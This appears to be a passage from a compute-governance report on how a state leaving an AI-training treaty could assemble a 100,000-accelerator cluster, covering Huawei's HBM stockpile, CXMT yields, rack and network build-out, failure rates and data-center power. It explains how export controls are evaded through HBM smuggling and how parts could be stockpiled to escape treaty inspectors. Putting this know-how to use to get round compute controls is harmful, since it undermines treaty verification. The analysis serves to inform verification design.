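Huawei designed two versions of its Ascend 950 around the shortage, both with the same logic dies. The 950DT uses HBM and can read four terabytes a second. The 950PR probably uses phone memory (LPDDR) and reads 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C. In a purported photograph of the 950PR, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT was already making LPDDR in large volumes by early 2026, in time for the 950PR.

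Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a prompt. Prefill, like many steps in training, needs much more arithmetic per byte read from memory than generating the answer does. The 950PR is half as fast as an H100 but has nearly the same ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth. In eight-bit arithmetic, it can do about 625 operations for each byte it reads, and an H100 can do about 590.

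A cluster of 100,000 950PRs would therefore have the peak computing power of about 50,000 H100s. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, it could reach the 10^24-operation training limit in their draft agreement in under six hours. The objection from Patel and colleagues is stronger for reinforcement learning, where a model generates large amounts of text and learns from the results. A state could train a basic model on these chips but find the later stages slow. For a first cluster, accepting this delay may be better than waiting a year or two for HBM.

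### CXMT's slow start

Once the stock ran out, Huawei would need a domestic source of HBM. The main candidate was ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, which had much of what a state would want for an emergency program. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that CXMT could process about 265,000 DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2025. Only about 5,000 of those went to HBM.

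They expect that number to grow quickly. The last column below shows how long CXMT would take to process the wafers for a million 24-gigabyte stacks, the number in the B200 cluster described earlier. Every row assumes SK Hynix's memory density and an overall yield of 25 percent, so the stacks would require about 68,000 wafers.

| Year-end | HBM wafers a month | Months to process wafers for one cluster |
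| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 5,000 | 14 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 30,000 | 2.3 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 55,000 | 1.2 |
| 2028 (forecast) | 100,000 | 0.7 |

The 25 percent yield comes from the model Wang and colleagues use for eight-layer HBM3. In that model, about 35 percent of the dies work, and 70 percent of the stacks made from working dies survive the later steps. CXMT has difficulty making the large dies, and stacking them causes cracks, warping and bad joints.

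The reports so far suggest a slower ramp-up than the forecast. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei by October 2025 and was aiming for large-scale manufacturing in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* also reported plans for mass production that year. By June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was increasingly likely to skip HBM3 and go straight to the newer HBM3E. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities.

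In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. The two reports are compatible if the August output was mostly samples. Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and one source told Reuters that the CXMT memory's performance was closer to HBM3. On November 25, Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) said that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume.

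That makes Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM in 2026 look optimistic. At four stacks per accelerator and a packaging yield of 80 percent, making that many would take 1.2 million stacks. Huawei ships what it calls its own HBM, but Downing notes that the company hasn't named the source.

CXMT was slow partly for commercial reasons, which the government of a withdrawing state could override. Wang and colleagues report that CXMT earned much higher margins on ordinary DRAM than on HBM in 2026, and its stock market prospectus doesn't mention HBM. But a government couldn't order better yields, and CXMT's were still poor after it had sent samples to several chip designers.

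Equipment was probably a smaller obstacle for CXMT than it would be after a treaty exit. CXMT expected the US government to blacklist it in 2024 and bought years' worth of tools in advance, but the government never blacklisted it. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT could still buy leading equipment for through-silicon vias from Japan. Even so, CXMT planned only limited production of HBM3E for the end of 2026, though it had started developing it as early as 2024. The earlier estimate of 13 to 21 months for a DRAM fab that orders HBM equipment at clock zero may therefore be too short for a company that has never made HBM.

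### The shortage after the stock

*Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had sold out there by late August 2026. The chip depends on the old memory, so the stock may have been running low, but strong demand could also explain the sellout. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000.

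In September, Huawei brought forward the release of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up (Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The chip is due in the first quarter of 2027. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reports that Huawei also cut the largest linked system of 960s from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts blamed limited production capacity and HBM supply, though a smaller system is also easier to connect.

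Huawei has told some customers that the new chip will rely largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves, according to a report by The Information summarized in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). A broker in Shenzhen put the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. That is seven to 11 times the price per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumed, depending on whether a unit holds 36 or 24 gigabytes. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules.

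The smugglers use a gap in those rules, which restrict a package based on its processor and not on the memory attached to it. One smuggler runs a company that designs processors too weak to be useful in any data center. Packaging firms outside China attach HBM to them, and couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China. Workshops then melt the solder, keep the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

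Nobody has published reliable figures for how much memory is smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that a year of smuggling supplied enough for 80,000 950DTs, or most of a first cluster. A government might therefore see smuggling as a useful supplement to a stockpile, but a two-year buildup would need a much larger source of memory.

### What stored parts do to the timetable

In the formula for finished accelerators, a stock of one part helps only until another part becomes the limit. Huawei had enough TSMC dies and Samsung memory ready for packaging at the same time to make well over a million chips. When SMIC added more dies, output couldn't rise with them because Huawei had no memory to match. A withdrawing state with a million HBM stacks but no packaging line would get very little use from them in the first months.

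A state with a complete set of parts could even have its first cluster ready before clock zero. If it had a die bank, it could start packaging on the day it withdrew. With a large packaging line and enough memory and substrates, it would have its first accelerators about two months later, while the repurposed fab was still working on its first AI wafers. Inspectors who watched only the fab would miss this production.

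Over two years, the size of the stock matters more. To bridge a gap in supply, the state needs

**stock = monthly use × months until a replacement arrives**

Suppose the state makes 20,000 working accelerators a month like the 910C, with eight HBM stacks each and a packaging yield of 80 percent. It would use 200,000 stacks a month. If domestic HBM takes two years to arrive, the state would need to stockpile 4.8 million stacks, which would cost about $1.2 billion at $15 per gigabyte. Every six months of delay in the domestic program would add 1.2 million stacks. Huawei's stockpile lasted more than a year after the December 2024 cutoff, but China still had no large domestic supply of HBM when the stockpile was running out.

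Stored parts also keep old designs in production. Huawei's remaining stacks were mostly HBM2E, an older generation, with 16 gigabytes each. The 950DT needs four stacks that each hold at least 24 gigabytes and deliver about one terabyte a second, roughly two and a half times the bandwidth of a stack in the 910C. Huawei's best use for the old stacks was therefore to keep making 910Cs. But Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, after which the 910C would need large dies from SMIC, whose process was less mature.

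The 910C is an older design than the 950, but it is more powerful when measured in H100-equivalents, at about 0.8 against 0.5. The comparison somewhat favors the 910C, because its figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the 950's is for eight-bit, which the 910C doesn't support natively. By this measure, the 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate account for nearly 40 percent of Huawei's computing power in 2026. A state planning to train one model within a year of withdrawal would lose little by choosing an older chip and storing every part for it.

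### Which parts are worth storing

Huawei used most of its memory within two years, so its case offers little evidence about how memory ages in storage. The storage times below reflect general practice in the electronics industry.

| Part | How it keeps | How ordinary a large stock looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI logic dies | Years in dry, sealed storage | Suspicious, since the dies have no other use |
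| HBM stacks | Years, but new designs may not accept them | Suspicious, since few other products use HBM |
| LPDDR or GDDR memory | Years | Ordinary in a country that makes phones or graphics cards |
| Finished substrates | Months to a few years, as moisture and aging solder pads cause faults | Ordinary in PC sizes, suspicious in accelerator sizes |
| Network switches | Years, but speeds double roughly every two years | Ordinary for a cloud company |
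| Optical parts | Years, if they stay clean and sealed | Ordinary for cloud and telecom companies |

Build-up film hardens in storage, so the state would do better to store finished substrates, which are cheap enough to buy in excess. Even at $200 each, the 125,000 needed for a first cluster would cost $25 million. At the price Huawei apparently paid TSMC, 250,000 logic dies would cost about $43 million, and a million 16-gigabyte HBM stacks would add $240 million.

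Switches and optical parts would probably cost more. If a cluster costs $50,000 per accelerator and networking makes up a tenth of that, the state would spend about $500 million on networking. The state could reduce the risk of obsolescence by installing the equipment in ordinary data centers and moving it after withdrawal. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has used shell companies to get TSMC to make the main switches for its large systems, and that it is stockpiling them. They offer less evidence for this than for their claims about the memory.

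The whole set would cost less than $1 billion, compared with about $5 billion for the finished cluster. At 5 percent interest, holding it for a year would cost around $40 million, a small expense for a government that was serious about leaving. The HBM and the AI dies are the hardest parts to explain to an inspector and take the longest to replace. An agreement that did not cover switches and substrates but counted every HBM stack, including those attached to useless processors, would still block most of the benefit of a secret stockpile.

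Stockpiled memory chips run out, but a stockpiled bonding machine can keep working for years, so it raises monthly output as well as removing the lead time of eight months or more. Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled machines too. When the United States announced new controls on chipmaking tools, Japan and the Netherlands often took six months to follow or never did, and Chinese companies rushed to order years' worth of equipment in the meantime. Such orders show up in suppliers' sales figures. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal, and a growing packaging industry could have produced the same increase.

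### Choosing the date

Washington chose the cutoff date, and Huawei and its suppliers had to react to it. They bought what Samsung had available, and some of it didn't fit Huawei's next chip. A state that plans its own withdrawal can start from an accelerator design, list every part it needs and buy the parts over several years in amounts that attract less attention. It can also wait to leave until the last part has arrived. In this respect, a planned stockpile could probably do more than Huawei's did.

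In other respects they overstate it. No inspectors were counting Huawei's memory, and Samsung could legally sell to China until the end of December 2024. A state might never be able to accumulate a million spare stacks under a treaty that tracks HBM from the factory to the data center. Huawei also had a working accelerator design, packaging contractors and experienced customers. A state leaving a long production ban would have to maintain such skills in secret or recover them after withdrawal.

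The supply available after the cutoff would also differ. Huawei could still get some tools from Japan, buy phone memory from CXMT and smuggle HBM out of a large world market. If a treaty had halted HBM production everywhere, a state that left it would find little to smuggle. If other countries were still making HBM and disagreed about punishing the state, it might be able to buy HBM openly.

The December 2024 rush also shows that a state could stockpile hardware during a treaty's notice period. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months' notice and Finke proposes four, but Samsung shipped enough memory for several clusters in one month. A notice period would give the other parties time to respond only if sales restrictions took effect on the day the state gave notice.

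## What builders' reports show about servers, networks and start-up

Most of the evidence on how finished accelerators become a working cluster comes from the companies that build the servers, racks and networks. They announce first shipments and large orders, but rarely report failed starts or the date useful training began. Their reports are therefore a better guide to how fast racks ship than to how soon a cluster works.

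### From accelerator to tested rack

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 Blackwell accelerators. Each board, which Culpium calls Bianca, carries two accelerators and one ordinary processor. The rack has 18 trays with two boards each, plus nine trays with switches. About 5,000 copper cables link the trays, and pipes bring cooling liquid to them. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs about 50,000 boards and 1,389 racks.

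The assembler then checks the pipes for leaks and runs the whole rack under load. SemiAnalysis puts the rack's power at about 125 kilowatts, while most data centers provide only 12 to 20 kilowatts per rack. A state that wanted 1,389 racks in three months would have to finish 107 a week. If each rack spent three days under load, 46 would be running at any time, and the test hall would need almost 6 megawatts and liquid cooling. The state could instead test the racks in the data center, but then it would have to do the repairs there too.

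### The NVL72's difficult first months

In November 2024, Data Center Dynamics relayed a report by The Information that Blackwell chips were overheating when 72 of them ran in one rack. Nvidia had asked its suppliers to change the rack's design several times. On November 18, Michael Dell posted a photo of what he called the world's first NVL72 shipment, on its way to the cloud company CoreWeave (TrendForce).

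Shipping in volume took much longer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* summarizes a Financial Times report from May 2025. Suppliers had spent several months dealing with overheating, leaks in the liquid cooling, software bugs and faulty connections between chips. They said shipments began at the end of the first quarter of 2025, four months after Dell's photo. One analyst said Nvidia had not given its suppliers enough time to prepare.

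In *Taiwanese Server Manufacturers Deny Overheating Issues with NVIDIA's GB200 AI Servers*, Zuhair reports that Taiwanese server makers had denied that the racks were overheating and claimed that production was on schedule. They had customers to reassure, so the later accounts from engineers in the same supply chain deserve more weight. But SemiAnalysis considered most of the racks' faults minor and mainly blamed Blackwell's design for the lower shipments.

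Output had recovered by about May 2025. Tunguz (2025), an investor, quotes Nvidia as saying that month that the largest cloud companies were each deploying nearly 1,000 racks a week. That figure probably described all the cloud companies together. In August, Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) gave a rate of about 1,000 racks a week for all production. Four cloud companies each installing 1,000 racks a week would also have used 15 million accelerators a year, but Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million in 2025.

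Nvidia and its suppliers therefore needed about six months to go from building the first rack to building 1,000 a week. At that rate, they could build the racks for a first cluster in 10 days.

### Did later racks repeat the trouble?

The next rack, the GB300, started much more smoothly. Factories converted their lines in late July and early August 2025, and Nvidia called the change "seamless." Nvidia had made the job easier by keeping the old Bianca board. It had planned a new board with replaceable accelerators, but two suppliers reported trouble installing them. With the old board, a technician who finds one dead accelerator must also replace the working one beside it.

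Tom's Hardware reported that coolant leaks persisted in GB200 racks that were already shipping in large numbers. High shipment numbers are therefore weak evidence that the racks work well after delivery.

Rubin, the third generation, had the fastest start. In July 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected reports that manufacturing problems would delay it (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). His denial proved correct, since production shipments began in August, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The earlier estimate of 400,000 Rubin accelerators in the first quarter of sales comes to about 5,600 racks, or more than 450 a week from the start. Huang said on the August call that the first generation was very hard because Nvidia had to reinvent its supply chain and rework its software.

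Nvidia's next rack design, Kyber, may bring new delays. SemiAnalysis blames a delay to 2028 on the midplane, a large circuit board inside the rack, according to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026). Nvidia says its plans haven't changed, according to *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026).

A withdrawing state would be better off copying a rack that its factories already build, or using ordinary servers with eight accelerators each. It would need 12,500 such servers, but Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on this kind in 2024. If the state wanted a new rack, it could check for leaks and hot spots before clock zero by using electric heaters in place of the accelerators. Faulty connections between chips would be harder to find without the real parts.

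### Two networks

Inside an NVL72 rack, each of the 72 accelerators can send data to the others at 900 gigabytes a second, even when all of them are sending at once. Between racks, the speed falls to 100 gigabytes a second. Engineers therefore divide a model so that the chips that exchange the most data share a rack. The network between racks carries less frequent traffic, such as the updates that groups of chips combine after each training step.

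The number of parts depends on the layout. Suppose each accelerator has one link to the slower network, at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second, and each switch has 128 ports of that speed. The switches form three layers. Those in the bottom and middle layers use half their ports for connections downward and half for connections upward, while those at the top use all their ports downward. At full speed, this design can connect up to

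**128³ / 4 = 524,288 accelerators**

With 64-port switches, the limit would be 65,536, too few for the first cluster.

Each accelerator takes up two ports in the bottom layer, two in the middle and one at the top. It also accounts for three links, each with a transceiver at both ends to turn electrical signals into light and back. The cluster needs

**switches = 5 × 100,000 / 128 ≈ 3,900**

**transceivers = 3 × 2 × 100,000 = 600,000**

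Copper cables could replace some optical links in the bottom layer, where distances are short. The state could also accept a slower top layer. Meta gave the top layer of its Llama 3 network only one-seventh of full capacity. Using that ratio here would cut the totals to about 2,600 switches and 430,000 transceivers.

Workers have to connect up to 300,000 links. If each takes 10 minutes, 200 people need 25 ten-hour days. They can lay much of the fiber before the racks arrive.

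### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by putting more of them on the fast network. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of 384 Ascend 910C accelerators in 48 servers. The servers fill 12 racks, and switches fill another four. Each server has seven switch chips for the fast network, and the switch racks have 112 more, for a total of 448. Two separate networks connect the system to other CloudMatrix systems and to the rest of the data center.

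Huawei's fast network has to cross between racks, so it needs optical links, while Nvidia's uses only copper. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 6,912 transceivers of 400 gigabits a second in one system, or 18 for each accelerator. The table compares a first cluster of each type. Its power figures use 125 kilowatts per NVL72 and 560 kilowatts per CloudMatrix, the second of which comes from heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*.

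| For 100,000 accelerators | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems | 1,389 | 261 |
| Racks, excluding the slower network's switches | 1,389 | 4,176 |
| Switch chips in the fast network | 25,000 | 117,000 |
| Optical transceivers | 430,000–600,000 (800 gigabits a second) | About 1.8 million (400 gigabits a second) |
| Power | 174 megawatts | 146 megawatts |
| H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 79,000 |

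The CloudMatrix cluster might need even more transceivers, because linking 261 systems could require another layer of switches. To match the NVL72 cluster's computing power, Huawei would need about 830 systems, with 13,000 racks and almost 6 million transceivers.

Nvidia announced a similar optical system for 256 H100s in 2022 but never produced it. Patel and colleagues attribute this to its cost, its power use and the unreliability of so many transceivers. They think such a system makes more sense for China, which has plenty of electricity, a strong networking industry and a shortage of good chips. A withdrawing state might be in a similar position. But Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, note that designing and deploying such a system typically takes several years, so the state would have to start long before it left the treaty.

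### Supply of switches, lasers and transceivers

Transceivers depend on lasers, which were scarce in the AI boom. In December 2025, TrendForce reported that Nvidia had reserved so much of the supply of one common type of laser that lead times stretched beyond 2027. TrendForce still expected shipments of transceivers running at 800 gigabits a second or faster to rise from 24 million in 2025 to nearly 63 million in 2026. The 600,000 transceivers in the first cluster would equal about nine days of 2025 shipments. A government that could have its order filled first would wait days or weeks, but a new customer without a contract could wait more than a year.

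There is less evidence on switch chips. Nvidia's networking revenue grew 18 percent in the quarter that ended in July 2026, and sales of its main Ethernet line were 2.6 times as high as a year earlier, so supply was expanding. The company also expected to remain short of supply until at least January 2028, but it was referring to all its products and didn't single out switches.

After a treaty exit, access to network parts would depend heavily on which state had left. Chinese companies make a large share of the world's transceivers but buy many of the fastest lasers from American and Japanese suppliers. A repurposed fab could make a few thousand switch chips from a small number of wafers if it had a finished design. Otherwise the state would need a stockpile of chips or a willing seller. It could also run each link at half speed, which would let it use older parts but slow the training.

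### Starting the cluster

Engineers begin start-up by sending test data over each link and looking for errors, which often come from dirt on a fiber or a loose plug. If 1 percent of the 300,000 links needed half an hour of work, 20 technicians could fix them in about two weeks. Engineers then run trial jobs on one rack, then on a row of racks, and finally on the whole cluster.

The software that decides which route data takes, and how to send it while the chips keep calculating, also needs tuning. *StrataCL* (2026), which presents a new communication library for CloudMatrix 384, reports that on the 910C the same cores that handle some of the arithmetic also do most of the communication work. According to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), these cores move data through a buffer of only a few hundred kilobytes, so they must split large transfers into many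 pieces. Engineers were still improving this software more than a year after Huawei introduced the system.

The cluster has to keep training when parts fail. In a typical run, all the accelerators finish one step before any of them starts the next, so a single failure can stop the whole run. The software regularly saves the state of the model, and after a failure it resumes from the last saved copy.

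The best published failure rates are now old. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. *OPT* (2022), on an earlier Meta model, describes about two months on 992 older Nvidia chips, with at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. That is nearly four times the Llama 3 failure rate per accelerator. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have a failure every 30 minutes at the Llama 3 rate and every eight minutes at the OPT rate.

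A standard approximation for the share of time that goes to useful work is

**useful share ≈ (1 − √(2C / M)) × M / (M + R)**

- C is the time needed to save the model.
- M is the average time between failures.
- R is the time needed to restart after one.

The formula assumes that the software saves the model at the best possible intervals. With 10 seconds per save and three minutes per restart, it gives 94 percent for Meta's Llama 3 cluster, which fits the reported figure. The table applies the formula to 100,000 accelerators. The middle row adds early hardware failures for a state that skipped burn-in and lost 1 percent of its accelerators in the first month.

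| Failure rate | Time between failures | Useful share, 3-minute restart | Useful share, 20-minute restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 30 minutes | 81% | 54% |
| Llama 3, plus 1% early failures | 18 minutes | 74% | 41% |
| OPT | 8 minutes | 58% | 23% |

Restarting quickly matters as much as having reliable chips, and it depends on software and practice. More optical parts would make failures more frequent. If each transceiver failed once in a million hours on average, the NVL72 cluster would lose one about every 100 minutes, and the CloudMatrix cluster would lose one about every 33 minutes. A good network can route around many of these faults without stopping the training run.

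100,000 H100s would pass the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement in about half a day, even if only 23 percent of their computing capacity did useful work.

### DeepSeek's failed training run

Frequent interruptions only slow a training run, but sometimes even an experienced team can't complete one. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged it to train the successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on them, even with Huawei engineers on site (The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*). Tom's Hardware lists the causes as unstable performance, slow connections between chips and the limits of CANN, Huawei's software for Ascend. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the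 Ascend chips for running finished models.

The chips were installed and could do useful work, but they were not a working cluster in the sense used here. The reports don't include how many chips DeepSeek used or how long it tried, so the length of the delay can't be worked out from them. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, so DeepSeek's failure doesn't prove that the chips couldn't train large models. DeepSeek had built its methods around Nvidia hardware, and changing chips meant reworking much of its software.

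Training on Huawei's chips seems to have progressed within a year. When DeepSeek previewed its V4 models in April 2026, Huawei said its chips had been used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model (The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*). Quartz (2026) notes that nobody outside the companies knows how large that part was, and Huawei had an obvious interest in claiming a share.

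### How much time start-up adds

Racks arrive over weeks or months, so the state can start up the first thousand accelerators while factories are still building the rest. Once the last racks arrive, only the work on them and the tests that need the whole cluster remain. About a month looks reasonable for this if the accelerators, racks and software have already trained large models together. That allows two weeks for repairing links and a few more for trial runs, during which the weakest accelerators fail.

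Start-up could take several months with a new accelerator or unfamiliar software, and DeepSeek's experience suggests it could take most of a year. A state leaving a long ban would probably be in this position. Under MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, its engineers could keep the training software up to date and test it on a few chips, but they could not practice handling the faults that appear only when tens of thousands of accelerators work together.

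## What lead times and fast builds show about power and buildings

The cluster can't start up until its site has electricity and cooling. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that electricity limits the growth of US computing power more than anything else does, a view many people share. Transformers and grid connections take years to get on average. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 100,000 accelerators in a converted factory about four months after work began, so a builder in a hurry can do far better than the averages.

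### From the power line to the rack

A large data center takes its electricity from a high-voltage line, usually at more than 100,000 volts. At the site's substation, a few large power transformers lower the voltage to tens of thousands of volts. Switchgear (heavy switches and circuit breakers) divides the power among the buildings and cuts off any part that develops a fault. Smaller transformers beside each building lower the voltage again, and power supplies in the racks convert the electricity to the direct current that chips use. A site with its own power plant may also need generator step-up transformers, which raise the generators' voltage.

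If the power supply fails, batteries take over at once and diesel generators start soon after. A training cluster needs this backup less than a bank does, since it can resume from the last saved copy of the model. A state in a hurry could leave out most of the generators and accept some lost training time.

Pumps carry the chips' heat outside to chillers, which work like large air conditioners, or to towers that evaporate water. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in satellite images of xAI's second site and estimated that they could cool about 200 megawatts of equipment.

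### Site power for 100,000 accelerators

Epoch AI estimates a site's peak power from the rated power of its chips. With its factors, the formula is

**site power = accelerators × power per chip × 1.74 × peak PUE**

The factor 1.74 adds the rest of the servers, the network and other computing equipment. The result up to that point is the IT power. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power, and the difference is mostly cooling. Epoch AI uses 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other builders. For 100,000 B200s at 1,000 watts each, this gives

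**100,000 × 1 kW × 1.74 × 1.2 to 1.4 ≈ 209 to 244 MW**

Real sites need more power. Each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, holds about 50,000 Blackwell accelerators and needs 147 megawatts at peak, so two buildings need 294 megawatts. Each Blackwell chip in these racks can draw 1,200 watts, which is enough to explain the difference at a peak PUE of 1.4.

The next table compares three kinds of cluster. The H100 row starts from Epoch AI's figure for xAI's first site. The Ascend row starts from the CloudMatrix cluster's 146 megawatts and adds Epoch AI's 14 percent for other computing equipment.

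| 100,000 accelerators | IT power, MW | Site power, MW | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 139 | 167–195 | 100,000 |
| B200 in NVL72 racks | 206 | 247–294 | 250,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 166 | 199–232 | 79,000 |

A first cluster therefore needs 170 to 300 megawatts. A chip factory can need as much, and the first phase of TSMC's plant in Arizona will draw 200 megawatts, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). A state with a large chip factory has probably already connected at least one site of this size to the grid.

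### Two separate waits

A builder waits for equipment and for permission to connect to the grid. Lead times cover only the equipment. The connection queue is the time the grid operator takes to study how the new site would change the flow of power, decide which lines need upgrading and have the work done. The two waits can overlap if the builder orders equipment before the study is finished.

| Wait | Where | Length | Source |
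| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power transformer | United States | 128 weeks (29 months) | Wood Mackenzie, second quarter of 2025 |
| Generator step-up transformer | United States | 143 weeks (33 months) | Same |
| Switchgear | United States | 44 weeks (10 months) | Same |
| Power transformer | International | Over 12 months for most, 24 for the largest | Rystad Energy, 2026 |
| Large power transformer | Most major markets | Well over 24 months | Fayyaz, March 2026 |
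| Grid connection, power plants | United States | 55 months (median) | Works in Progress, for 2023 |
| Grid connection, data centers | Virginia and the PJM grid | Over 5 years | Cleanview |
| Grid connection | Europe | 4 years (average) | Zhou |

These figures cover different groups. The American equipment averages come from *Mind the gap*, part of Wood Mackenzie's regular tracking of suppliers. The firm's *Making the connection* (2025) explains that Wood Mackenzie sorts transformers by type, not voltage, so one average can combine a small substation unit with a very large one. The figures are also more than a year old. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* uses the firm's own market data. Fayyaz's *24+ Month Lead Times* (2026) cites a 2024 International Energy Agency survey in which industry participants reported that lead times had almost doubled on average since 2021.

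One estimate of transformer lead times is much longer than the rest. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), reports that lead times have risen from 24–30 months before the AI boom to four or five years. But Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer* gives about 50 weeks for 2021, and Fayyaz gives seven to 14 months for the period before the pandemic. The NYU DRI figures probably describe only the largest or most specialized units.

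None of these surveys cover gas turbines. According to Gizmodo, SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, signed contracts early that year to buy $925 million worth of turbines through 2029. That schedule is one sign of a long queue for turbines.

The American connection queue is long partly because many applications never lead to anything. By October 2025, data center requests to join the main Texas grid totaled 143.5 gigawatts, far more than the grid's record demand of 85.9. Nationally, developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the connection requests made since 2000. Works in Progress blames a first-come, first-served rule that leaves valuable projects behind speculative ones. The 55-month figure also covers power plants, which supply the grid, so it is only a rough guide for data centers. The five-year wait reported by Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, and the European average in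 Zhou's *Multiscale Power-Grid Intelligence for AI Data Centres* apply more closely to a new cluster.

Comparable averages for China are scarce, but its grid was better prepared. According to Wood Mackenzie, electricity use there grew by an average of 8 percent a year over two decades, while American demand barely grew. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026) reports that China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. After touring the country's AI hubs, the technology analyst Rui Ma said that people there treated energy "as a given" (Fortune (2025)). Energy is less of a given in the big eastern cities, where most Chinese data centers are. In Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US*, the energy researcher Anders Hove says that these cities have power supply problems and have restricted new data centers.

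A government can decree that its own site be connected to the grid first, and it can take transformers meant for other customers. A 300-megawatt site needs roughly 400 megavolt-amperes of large transformers, including a spare. Rystad expects nearly 200,000 megavolt-amperes of new annual factory capacity to open in 2026, enough for about 500 such sites a year. Lead times are long mainly because many buyers are waiting, so a single priority order could arrive much sooner.

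An embargo would matter less to China, the world's largest producer of transformers and switchgear, than to Europe, which gets 42 percent of its power transformers from suppliers outside Europe.

### Four sites

Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company statements to reconstruct how several large AI data centers were built. The dates below come mainly from its *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Huawei Horinger*.

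| Site | What existed | Work began | First operation | About 100,000 accelerators | Full load (IT power) | Early power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Former appliance factory | Apr 2024 | Jul 2024 | Sep 2024, after 4 months | 340 MW, Jul 2025 | Mobile gas turbines |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | A building, and an old power plant nearby | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | Oct 2025, after 8 months | 946 MW, Jun 2026; 1,531 MW forecast for Feb 2027 | Gas turbines and batteries |
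| Abilene, Texas | Land with a 200 MW substation | May 2024 | Sep 2025 | Dec 2025, after 19 months | 824 MW, Nov 2026 (estimate) | Grid, plus on-site turbines |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Cleared land | Oct 2023 | Jun 2025 | Aug 2026, after 34 months | 351 MW, Feb 2028 (forecast) | Probably the grid |

The dates are approximate. Epoch AI often infers that a building is running from finished cooling equipment, moving fans or cars in the parking lot. Its cooling model could in principle be off by a factor of two, though it was very close in the two cases Epoch AI could check. The date when Colossus 1 reached 100,000 accelerators is based partly on Musk's own statements.

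#### Colossus 1

xAI converted a factory in Memphis where Electrolux had made appliances. Musk switched on the first accelerators in July 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*. At the time, the site could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid, enough for about 4,000 H100s. xAI brought in gas turbines, eventually with a total capacity of 422 megawatts.

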